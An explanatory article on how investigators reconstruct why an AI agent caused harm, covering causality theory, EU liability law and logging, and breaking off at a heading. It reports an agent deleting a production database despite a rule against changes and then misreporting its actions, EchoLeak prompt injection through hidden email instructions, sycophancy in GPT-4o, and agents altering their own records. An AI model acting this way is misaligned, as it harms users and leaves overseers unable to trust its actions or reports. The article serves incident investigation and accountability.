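# Forensic reconstruction of why an AI system caused harm

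## What an investigator of an AI incident is trying to find out

Forensic reconstruction of an AI incident means establishing what an AI system did and why, after it has caused harm. An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a similar definition, which counts as harm injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the EU's AI Act applies the term "serious incident" mainly to harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses.

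Many recent incidents involve AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed from 2022 through 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action, and 81 of those (24%) led to real harm. The rest are mostly demonstrations by researchers, so the 24% is not an estimate of risk. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) examines 72 incidents that caused harm outside the laboratory and finds no attacker in 62. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. So an investigator is often examining a system that caused harm while doing a job somebody had given it, with no attacker involved.

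News reports of AI incidents usually give the outcome but not the mechanism. Wang and colleagues point out that a deletion can come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each cause needs a different fix. Methods for telling these causes apart are still new. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they call the first empirical forensic study of a personal AI assistant, and write that little is known about how to reconstruct such a system's internal state and actions.

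### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit influences the next. The network takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this loop, which produces everything a model writes, including a command that deletes a database.

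*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with numbers. The input is "The dog chased" and the toy vocabulary has three words. The network computes a raw score *z* for each: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". This formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car", so about one run in ten continues with "car". The probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 at τ = 0.5 (the 0.90 printed in the paper does not match its own formula) and falls to about 0.50 at τ = 2.

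Because the model chooses each token by a random draw, the same recorded input can give different outputs, a property known as nondeterminism. A record that holds only the chosen token doesn't show whether the model gave that token a 66% or a 10% probability. An investigator can't tell from one run whether the model would nearly always have written a harmful command in that situation or would have done so only rarely.

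The weights come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into stages. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's predictions are wrong. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on a chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards some and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

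Training leaves a model with dispositions, which are tendencies to act in similar ways across similar situations. If training rewarded the model for finishing tasks but never for stopping to ask, it may tend to continue where a careful employee would have paused. Nobody writes such a tendency into the model as an explicit rule, and no file lists it.

### From model to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The tools might be a command line, a browser, a mailbox or a database connection.

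The software around the model, called scaffolding, first assembles the context, the full text the model receives before it produces an output. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the company that deploys the agent. The user's request, the session history, and any documents or tool results so far come next. The model then writes its next step, such as a command. The scaffolding executes the command, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again. Many current models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they act.

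Apart from chance, only the model's weights and its context shape what it writes within a single run. A warning in a file that the agent never opened has no effect on it, but an outdated document that it did open becomes part of the same text as the user's instruction.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a software company uses an agent for routine maintenance, and an employee asks it to clear up a test server. The agent lists the databases it can reach, which include the customer database. It searches the company's internal documents, retrieves a note listing that database as retired, and then deletes the database. The note was wrong, and customers were still using the database.

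The company's engineers come up with four candidate causes:

- the retrieved note, which described a live database as retired;
- the system prompt, which contained no rule to ask for confirmation before deleting anything;
- the model's training, which had rewarded finishing tasks;
- the credential (the access key the company had given the agent), which covered live systems as well as the test server.

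All four descriptions can be true at once, and each suggests a different repair: correcting the note, adding a line to the prompt, retraining or replacing the model, or issuing a key with fewer permissions. Investigators may be tempted to name whichever problem is easiest to fix as the cause.

The engineers in the invented case cannot assume that a rule in the system prompt would have saved their database. In a real incident in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of another company, SaaStr. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had production credentials and a task that seemed to need a database change, but it also had a standing rule against making changes.

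### Four questions inside one

"Why did the agent delete the database?" is really four questions, and an answer to one can leave the others untouched.

An investigator tries to establish what happened: which command ran, when, under which credential, and what data disappeared. The evidence comes from the database server's records and from the log, which stores individual events such as prompts, tool calls and results. The agent's own account is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt incidents offline to test their causes, used code to assess the harm from the final state of the environment because agents misreport their actions, as the Replit agent did.

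*What in that run produced the action?* The investigator takes the model as given and asks what in its context led to the deletion. The note is the most obvious possible cause, but the wording of the employee's request might have been enough on its own. To find out, the investigator needs the complete context at the moment of the deletion and the execution trace, which is the ordered record of the whole run with the links between its steps. Reading the chain of thought and running the agent again without the note may also help. Much of this evidence is easily lost. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that the assembled context usually disappears when the request ends unless somebody stores it.

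An investigator may want to know why the model was disposed to act as it did. The model may delete on thin evidence in many settings, and a different model with the same context might have stopped to ask. One run cannot show whether either is true. The investigator needs to see how the model behaves across many similar situations, and then needs the training data, the reward and the weights to explain that behaviour.

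*Why did nothing stop it?* The answer lies mostly outside the model, in permissions, confirmation steps, backups and human review. The evidence includes the scope of the credential, who approved it and the reason they gave. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, presents aviation as the example to follow, because air accident investigators almost always study the chain of organisational decisions behind a technical failure, such as maintenance schedules and training protocols. An investigator can often make progress on this question without understanding the model. For example, a credential that worked only on the test server would have blocked the deletion whatever the model wrote.

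Different parties also hold different parts of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that deploys it has the prompts, logs and traces but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider has the weights and training data, and in the example it links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. An outside regulator starts with little more than the harmful outputs and cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. Because the case is hypothetical, it doesn't show that tracing a behaviour to training data works this well in practice. But the division of evidence is realistic, and it applies to the case of the deleted database. The software company can work on three of the questions from its own records, but it depends largely on the provider to investigate the model's disposition.

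### Sorting the candidate causes

Investigators also need a way to make sure they have not overlooked a possible cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for this, based on the study of human error in fields such as aviation. The framework divides the factors behind an incident into three categories.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same across uses: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled these factors, and the framework sorts them by function into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which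 immediately precede the harm. Ezell and colleagues stress that the mental vocabulary only classifies observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

Applied to the invented case, the framework gives this sorting:

| Candidate cause | Category | Closest entry in the framework | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note recording the database as retired | Contextual | Information that is false, outdated or vague | Log of the documents the agent retrieved |
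| No rule to ask for confirmation | System | Underspecified system prompt | The system prompt in force at the time |
| Training that rewarded finishing tasks | System | Feedback that sets the wrong trade-off between goals | Training documentation and change logs |
| Credential covering live systems | Contextual | Excessive tool access | Record of what the key opened and how the agent got it |

The four candidates are meant to explain the agent's cognitive error, which the investigator has to identify separately. The agent may have drawn a conclusion from misleading information, which is a failure of understanding and would lead the investigator to look at the note. Or it may have had signs that the note was out of date and deleted the database anyway. That is a failure of decision-making, and would lead the investigator to look at the training or the system prompt.

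Ezell and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a real case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public advisories don't contain enough information to determine which happened. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

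The authors acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a reward function is part of the system, but it encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise filing a factor wherever that best helps to find a remedy. This is sensible, but it means that a factor's category doesn't show how much it contributed. The framework generates hypotheses, which then have to be tested separately, and even a developer with full access can fail to confirm one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. The company tentatively explained that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have tipped the balance in combination.

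The framework is weakest at explaining why nothing stopped the harm. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as an example has four levels, and two of them, organisational influences and unsafe supervision, concern the people around the operator. None of the three categories for agents corresponds to these levels, so an investigator could fill in every row of the table above without asking who approved the credential.

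### Monitoring, explanation and blame

Reconstruction depends on live monitoring but has a different purpose. Monitoring is meant to detect trouble while a system operates, and it also preserves much of the material that investigators later use. But it misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers also keep monitoring data for their own operational needs, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that a forensic finding must survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. To meet that standard, investigators need proof that nobody altered the records.

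Incident investigation is also related to research on how networks compute their outputs. That research aims to explain how a model works across many inputs, while an investigator wants to explain one run. Suppose researchers established that the model in the invented case has a strong tendency to finish tasks. That tendency might still have played no part in the deletion, since the note could have misled a cautious model just as well.

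Blame is harder to separate from the search for causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include "who or what is responsible" in the investigator's job, while Sidhu and colleagues see the main goal of incident analysis as preventing the next incident. These aims require different findings. An investigator can find that a credential allowed the deletion without deciding what a careful engineer would have done, but needs that standard to blame the engineer who issued it.

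Public accounts often conflate the two. Wang and colleagues mention a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, though the broadcaster's own investigation found human error. They also have to simplify in their catalogue. Where a report names several causes, they record the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. This rule is reasonable for counting incidents, but the invented case would be labelled "wrong target" whichever of the four candidate explanations the engineers ended up believing.

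## What it means for something to have caused the harm

The usual legal test for a cause is the but-for test: a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the deletion of the customer database has several causes. Suppose the agent would not have deleted the database if the note had been correct, and could not have deleted it with a narrower credential. Then the error in the note and the breadth of the credential are both but-for causes, and the test does not rank them. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) describes a case with the same structure, in which a forest fire needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match.

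The but-for test can also miss a cause that plainly exists. Suppose the company in the invented case also has an inventory note that, like the migration note, wrongly lists the live database as retired. The agent's search returns the migration note, and the agent reads it, stops searching and deletes the database. Without that note, the agent would have gone on to the inventory note and deleted the database anyway. The deletion would also have happened without the inventory note, which the agent never opened, so the test counts neither note as a cause.

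Philosophers call this preemption. In the standard example, which Halpern repeats, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, yet people still say that Suzy's throw broke it. Similarly, an engineer who removes the migration note, runs the agent again and sees the database disappear a second time could easily conclude that the note wasn't a cause, even though it was the one document that misled the agent.

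### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that handles preemption. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The definition works on a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the others. Factors outside the model supply the starting values.

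The case of the two notes needs five variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- M: the migration note is among the company's documents
- I: the inventory note is among the company's documents
- RM: the agent reads the migration note
- RI: the agent reads the inventory note
- D: the agent deletes the database

Three equations connect them:

RM = M

RI = 1 if I = 1 and RM = 0; otherwise 0

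D = 1 if RM = 1 or RI = 1; otherwise 0

In the actual run M, I, RM and D were 1, and RI was 0. Under Halpern's 2015 version, X = x (one variable with its actual value, or several together) is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X really had the value x, and φ really happened.
- AC2: φ would not have happened if X had had some other value x′, while some set of other variables W kept the values w that they actually had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where each arrow means setting a variable by hand and ignoring its equation.
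- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

The definition differs from the but-for test in AC2, which allows a set W of other variables to be frozen. This adds the cases that the but-for test misses. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

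If we freeze RI at its actual value of 0 and set M to 0, the agent reads neither note and the database survives, so the migration note is an actual cause. We single out this note because the agent never read the other one, and freezing RI builds that fact into the test. If we instead set I to 0, the agent still reads the migration note and deletes the database, whichever other variables we freeze at their actual values. The inventory note is therefore not a cause.

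The 2001 version lacked the restriction to actual values, so an investigator could set the other variables to values they had never had. A counterexample soon followed. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2015 version excludes that scenario because B didn't fire.

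If the agent had read both notes, and either would have been enough, the pair would be the cause under the 2015 version, and each note only part of it. In a similar example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is, although Halpern notes that people applying the law would typically want to count the smaller one as contributing. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. With an agent, nobody knows beforehand how much misleading text is enough to produce the harm, so investigators have to find that out before they can apply the definition.

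### Objections: the choice of model and the idea of what is normal

The result depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out RM and RI and writes only that the agent deletes the database if either note exists, the two notes become interchangeable. The finding against the migration note therefore rests on evidence of what the agent opened. Adding detail doesn't always settle the matter. In an example from Halpern, lightning and a match both occur, and either would have been enough to start a forest fire. In the simplest model, each is only part of a cause. If variables are added to record whether the fire came from lightning alone, a match alone or both, each becomes a full cause. If the only added variable records "a match and no lightning", the lightning is the sole cause and the match isn't part of one.

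Halpern defends this dependence on the choice of model, because the variables reflect what the person building the model cares about. That is a reasonable answer for a theory of how people use the word "cause", but it is less satisfactory in a dispute, where two parties could agree on every event and still reach different causes because they built different models. Investigators should at least publish their variables and equations with the finding, so that others can challenge them.

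Another objection is that the equations leave out what people regard as normal. An engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Few people would say that the flip caused the arrival. But suppose the model has separate variables for the train taking the left track and taking the right track. An investigator can freeze "left track" at "no" and imagine the switch unflipped, which is the same method that identified the migration note. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause.

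Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causality involves more than structural equations, and combined the definition with a theory of what normally happens. An imagined scenario can then be used to show causation only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. A scenario in which a train disappears from the track it was sent down fails that test. One in which an agent never opens the inventory note probably passes, since a search can easily miss a document, but that is a judgement about how agents behave that the equations don't supply.

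Judgements about normality matter even more for things that people failed to do. The database would have survived if somebody had happened to unplug the server that afternoon, so the failure to unplug it is a cause by the but-for test. Taking normality into account rules it out. It is harder to decide whether the lack of a rule to ask for confirmation was a cause. It counts as one if most companies put such a rule in their system prompts, but perhaps not if hardly any do. A finding about cause then depends on industry practice, much as a finding about blame would. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is right, his own included, and that the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

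### This event, or events like it

Halpern separates actual causes, which concern particular events, from general causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". "Outdated notes make agents delete live databases" is a general claim about risk, and it can be true even if the notes made no difference in a particular run. Conversely, if an agent misreads a harmless error message once in ten thousand runs and deletes a database as a result, the misreading caused that deletion, even though such misreadings are rare. An engineer who wants fewer deletions mostly needs the general claim, while a customer who wants compensation needs the claim about the particular deletion.

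Chance makes it harder to establish what caused a single event. Structural equations give one definite outcome for given circumstances, but a language model draws its tokens at random. An investigator could treat the random draws as outside factors, but rarely knows what they would have produced if the note had been missing, and so can usually estimate only how likely the harm would have been without it.

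Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor and the harm both did occur. Go back to the version of the case with a single note, and suppose that the engineers run the agent many times, leaving the note in or taking it out at random. (Measuring such rates is the job of counterfactual replay, which has its own section below.) The agent deletes the database in 80% of runs with the note and in 40% of runs without it. Call these rates p1 and p0. Because the engineers assigned the note independently of everything else that affects the outcome, Tian and Pearl's bounds apply:

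max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

The lower bound is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8, or 50%. The upper bound is (1 − 0.4) / 0.8, or 75%.

To see where the gap comes from, imagine 100 runs and suppose that each has a fixed outcome with the note and a fixed outcome without it. Both of these distributions fit the measured rates:

| What the agent would do in the run | Runs if PN is 50% | Runs if PN is 75% |
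|---|---|---|
| Delete with or without the note | 40 | 20 |
| Delete only with the note | 40 | 60 |
| Delete only without the note | 0 | 20 |
| Never delete | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 runs end in deletion with the note and 40 without it. Among those 80, the note was necessary in 40 runs in one column and 60 in the other. More runs would measure the 80% and the 40% more precisely, but they would not show which column is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the note. Tian and Pearl prove that 40 and 60 are the tightest bounds the data allow, so only a further assumption can narrow them.

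One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the note never prevents a deletion. The "delete only without the note" row must then be zero, and PN is exactly 50%. Monotonicity is often reasonable for a poison but doubtful for a note, because in some runs the word "retired" might lead the agent to check for recent activity and discover that customers were still using the database. If instead the random draws make a run's outcome with the note uninformative about its outcome without it, PN is 60%, the same as the share of all runs without the note in which the database survives. The rates alone don't show which assumption is right.

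### Narrowing the range

Facts about the actual run can help more than extra runs. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from additional measured variables. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in half the runs the agent checks when the database was last used before it searches for documents. When it makes that check, it deletes the database in 60% of runs with the note and in none without it. When it skips the check, it deletes the database in every run with the note and in 80% without it. The averages are still 80% and 40%, but the lower and upper bounds on PN are equal within each group. PN is 100% for a run with the check and 20% for a run without it, because in the second case the agent would probably have deleted the database anyway. An investigator could tell from the record of the actual run which figure applies. *Bounding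 Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that partial knowledge of the causal structure can also tighten the bounds by ruling out some of the distributions that the rates alone would allow.

Old company records are a poor substitute for the experiment. Most databases listed as retired in a note really are retired, and an agent may have other reasons to delete those. The difference in deletion rates between databases with and without such a note therefore combines the effect of the note with the effect of the database's condition.

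Such records can be very informative, though, when combined with an experiment. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug as an example. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't. A simple calculation from those rates gives a probability of only 12.5% that the drug caused a given death. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, and 28 of the 1,000 who don't take it die. Together, the two sets of figures put PN at 100%. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have lived without the drug. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but an investigator who has both replays and records of ordinary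 use should still analyse them together.

Preemption is a problem here too. If the inventory note stays among the documents, the agent may delete the database in 80% of runs even without the migration note. The bounds on PN for the migration note then fall to 0% and 25%, even though that note misled the agent. To apply the Halpern-Pearl idea, the engineers would have to compare against runs in which the agent reads neither note. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that their probabilities are too crude for harms that arise in several stages, and that the definition has to include the steps in between.

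### Comparing the result with "more likely than not"

In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that a causal link is more likely than not, so its probability must be above 50%. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility. The relative risk is the probability of harm with the suspected cause divided by the probability without it. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that harm which followed the suspected cause would not have happened without it. If nothing else distorts the comparison, PN is at least 1 minus the inverse of the relative risk, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above 50%.

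In the invented case, the relative risk is 2, so the probability that the note caused the deletion is at least 50%, exactly at the threshold, and could be as high as 75%. If the deletion rate without the note were 39% instead of 40%, the lower bound would rise to just over 51% and the claimant would pass. With 100 runs in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a one-point difference.

A ratio below 2 also doesn't show that the note was probably irrelevant. If the agent deleted the database in 50% of runs without the note, the relative risk would be 1.6 and PN would lie between 37.5% and 62.5%. The criterion protects defendants from weak statistical claims, but it also rejects some that are true.

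### When the cause is too complex to prove

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, shifts part of the burden of proof. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, whether or not they were at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

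Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

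Article 10(4) covers cases that remain obscure even after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The articles set no numerical threshold for "likely", so it is unclear whether a probability range of 50% to 75% would be enough.

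The range also concerns the wrong factor. Legally, the defect must have caused the damage, but the experiment varied the note, which the manufacturer didn't write. A claimant would first have to argue that an agent that deletes a live database based on one outdated note is defective, meaning less safe than people may expect. Investigators would then test whether that defect caused the damage by comparing this agent with one that checks before it deletes.

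The software company couldn't bring that claim for its own loss, because the European Union's directive compensates only natural persons and covers lost data only if nobody used them for professional purposes. A customer who kept private photographs in the deleted database might qualify. The software company's wrong note would not reduce what the manufacturer owed that customer, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce liability under the directive. The manufacturer could still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Opacity can therefore support the manufacturer's defence as well as bring a claimant a presumption.

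The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

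Many member states were late. In early November, *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 states under way and 13, including France and Spain, showing no significant progress. That count missed Germany, which published its act on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible ministry said it would meet the deadline. The wording will also vary. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty a claimant must show.

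A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that under Germany's version, courts can also order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers that nobody has sued. Where evidence is divided between the company that deploys an agent and the provider of its model, the provider could therefore have to hand over records in a case against the firm that built the agent. But third parties may withhold their trade secrets. If they disclose nothing, the court can impose penalties, but the presumption of a defect doesn't apply.

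Italy has gone further with a decree specific to AI. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree has been in force since 30 September 2026 and provides for disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation for anyone harmed by an AI system. At EU level, the Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive never became law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for such legislation to recent incidents with agents, including harm during testing and before commercial release. In late October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

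## Logs: what has to be recorded

A court can order a company to disclose its records, but only those the company kept. In the invented case, the database server may have logged only that a command sent under the maintenance credential deleted the customer database at 14:32:07. That entry shows what happened but not why, because it would be the same whether the agent trusted the outdated note, misread the employee's request or never searched the documents.

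The line records what the system did, but to explain the deletion, the engineers also need a record of what the model received. Conventional logging often omits this because engineers developed it for programs whose behaviour they can work out from the source code. When such a program fails, a time and an error code may be enough to find the faulty line of code. A language model runs the same code for every output, harmful or not, so the code alone can't explain why one output was harmful.

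### What to record for each action

Ezell and colleagues give a longer list of what developers and deployers should keep for investigators, which includes most of the items below. The last column shows how each item applies to the invented case.

| Record | Question it answers | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context exactly as assembled | What did the model receive? | Whether the note was in the context, and in what wording |
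| Model version | Which model wrote the output? | Which model the engineers should test |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | How random was the draw? | Whether deletion rates in a test apply to the live agent |
| Raw output | What did the model write? | Whether the model or the scaffolding chose the customer database |
| Tool call and returned result | What ran, and what came back? | Whether the search also returned a newer document |
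| State of the outside system, before and after | Was the agent's information true, and what did the action change? | Whether the database showed recent customer activity |
| Permissions | What could the agent do, and who allowed it? | Whether somebody meant the key to cover live systems |
| Time and identity | Who acted, and in what order? | Whether this agent, another agent or an employee sent the command |

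The log has to record the model's input exactly as assembled because scaffolding often shortens documents to fit the context. Suppose a note ended with the line "status not confirmed since March" and the scaffolding cut it off. Engineers who open the note in the document store will see the warning and conclude that the agent ignored it. They will then look for a fault in the model's training, although the model never received the line.

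Recording the model's raw output helps investigators avoid blaming the model for a fault in the scaffolding. If the model wrote "delete the test database" and a faulty setting in the scaffolding sent the command to the live server, the server's log would look the same as if the model had targeted the live database. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend separate logs for every component, including filters, the code that parses the model's output, and any second model that checks the first one's work.

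Investigators are most likely to lack a record of the outside system's state, since neither the model nor the scaffolding logs it by default. That state is also easy to destroy by accident. Someone at the company will want to correct the note within the hour, and unless the document store keeps old versions, the correction will erase the text the agent read.

The raw output should include the chain of thought if the model writes one. A section below discusses whether that reasoning is true. Even with a complete log, a second run may produce a different output, as the section on nondeterminism explains.

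### Who holds the records

According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the deployer, which runs the system and serves it to users, can in principle see every input and output, but may choose not to store them out of respect for users' privacy. A tool provider sees only the traffic with its own service.

In the invented case, the software company deploys the AI system and runs the database, so it could have kept records of most of the items in the table. The model's provider knows exactly which version answered the request. If the company had rented its database from a cloud service, a third firm would hold the only independent record of the deletion.

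Investigators join such records through shared identifiers. The scaffolding gives each run and each tool call a number and sends both numbers with the request, and the database server writes them next to the command. Without these numbers, investigators have to match entries by time and can easily make mistakes. If the server's clock runs four seconds behind and two agents share a credential, either agent could have made the deletion logged at 14:32:07. Records are also harder to match when agents start other agents. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for detecting when an agent has created a sub-agent.

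Companies don't keep everything, partly because the context grows with every step and storing it each time takes a lot of space. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and a run has 100 steps, storing every context in full takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. Storing only the additions takes 200,000, about a fiftieth as much. The smaller record is enough if engineers can rebuild each context exactly, but to do that they also need the version of the scaffolding that assembled it.

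Privacy is harder to deal with, because a maintenance agent may read customer records while it works, and a complete log then becomes a second copy that the company has to protect. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the complete ones for investigators who ask. They report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases.

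Keeping logs for thirty days is enough when an agent deletes a database, which customers notice at once, but far too short for the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagine, whose bias may become visible only after many screening and selection decisions over a long period. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer wherever an incident would be more likely or more severe, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

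### Keeping the records intact

An agent may be able to change its own records. The maintenance agent's credential covered live systems, and if the logs were on one of them, the agent could have deleted the evidence together with the database. (Agents did alter records in 2026, as the section on the Hugging Face incident describes.)

Append-only storage protects against this by allowing new entries but not changes to old ones or deletions. The storage also has to be in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can open, and the scaffolding sends each entry there. The storage's administrators could still alter the log, and they may work for the company whose conduct is in question. A hash chain makes their changes detectable.

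A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(e_i ‖ h_(i−1))

Here e_i is entry i, h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

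A toy version makes the effect visible. Represent each entry by a number, start with h_0 = 0, and let the function be 7 times the entry plus 3 times the previous hash, keeping only the last two digits. Someone later changes the second entry from 45 to 46:

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the documents | 12 | 84 | 84 |
| Agent reads the note | 45, changed to 46 | 67 | 74 |
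| Agent deletes the database | 78 | 47 | 68 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain now gets 74 for the second entry, while the log still contains 67. To hide the change, whoever made it has to replace 67 with 74. The third hash and every hash after it are then wrong.

A person who controls the storage can recalculate every hash and end up with a consistent chain. The company therefore has to send the latest hash at short intervals to somebody it doesn't control, such as an auditor. If the auditor's copy later differs from the log's hash for the same entry, somebody has changed the log. Entries written since the last hash was sent aren't protected, so an administrator can remove them without leaving a trace.

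A hash chain also can't prove that an entry was true when the scaffolding wrote it. If a bug produced the entry "employee confirmed the deletion" when nobody had confirmed anything, the chain will preserve the false entry. It can't reveal events that nobody logged, either. To find false or missing entries, investigators need a second record from a different source, such as the database server's log, to compare with the agent's.

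### The Tempe crash

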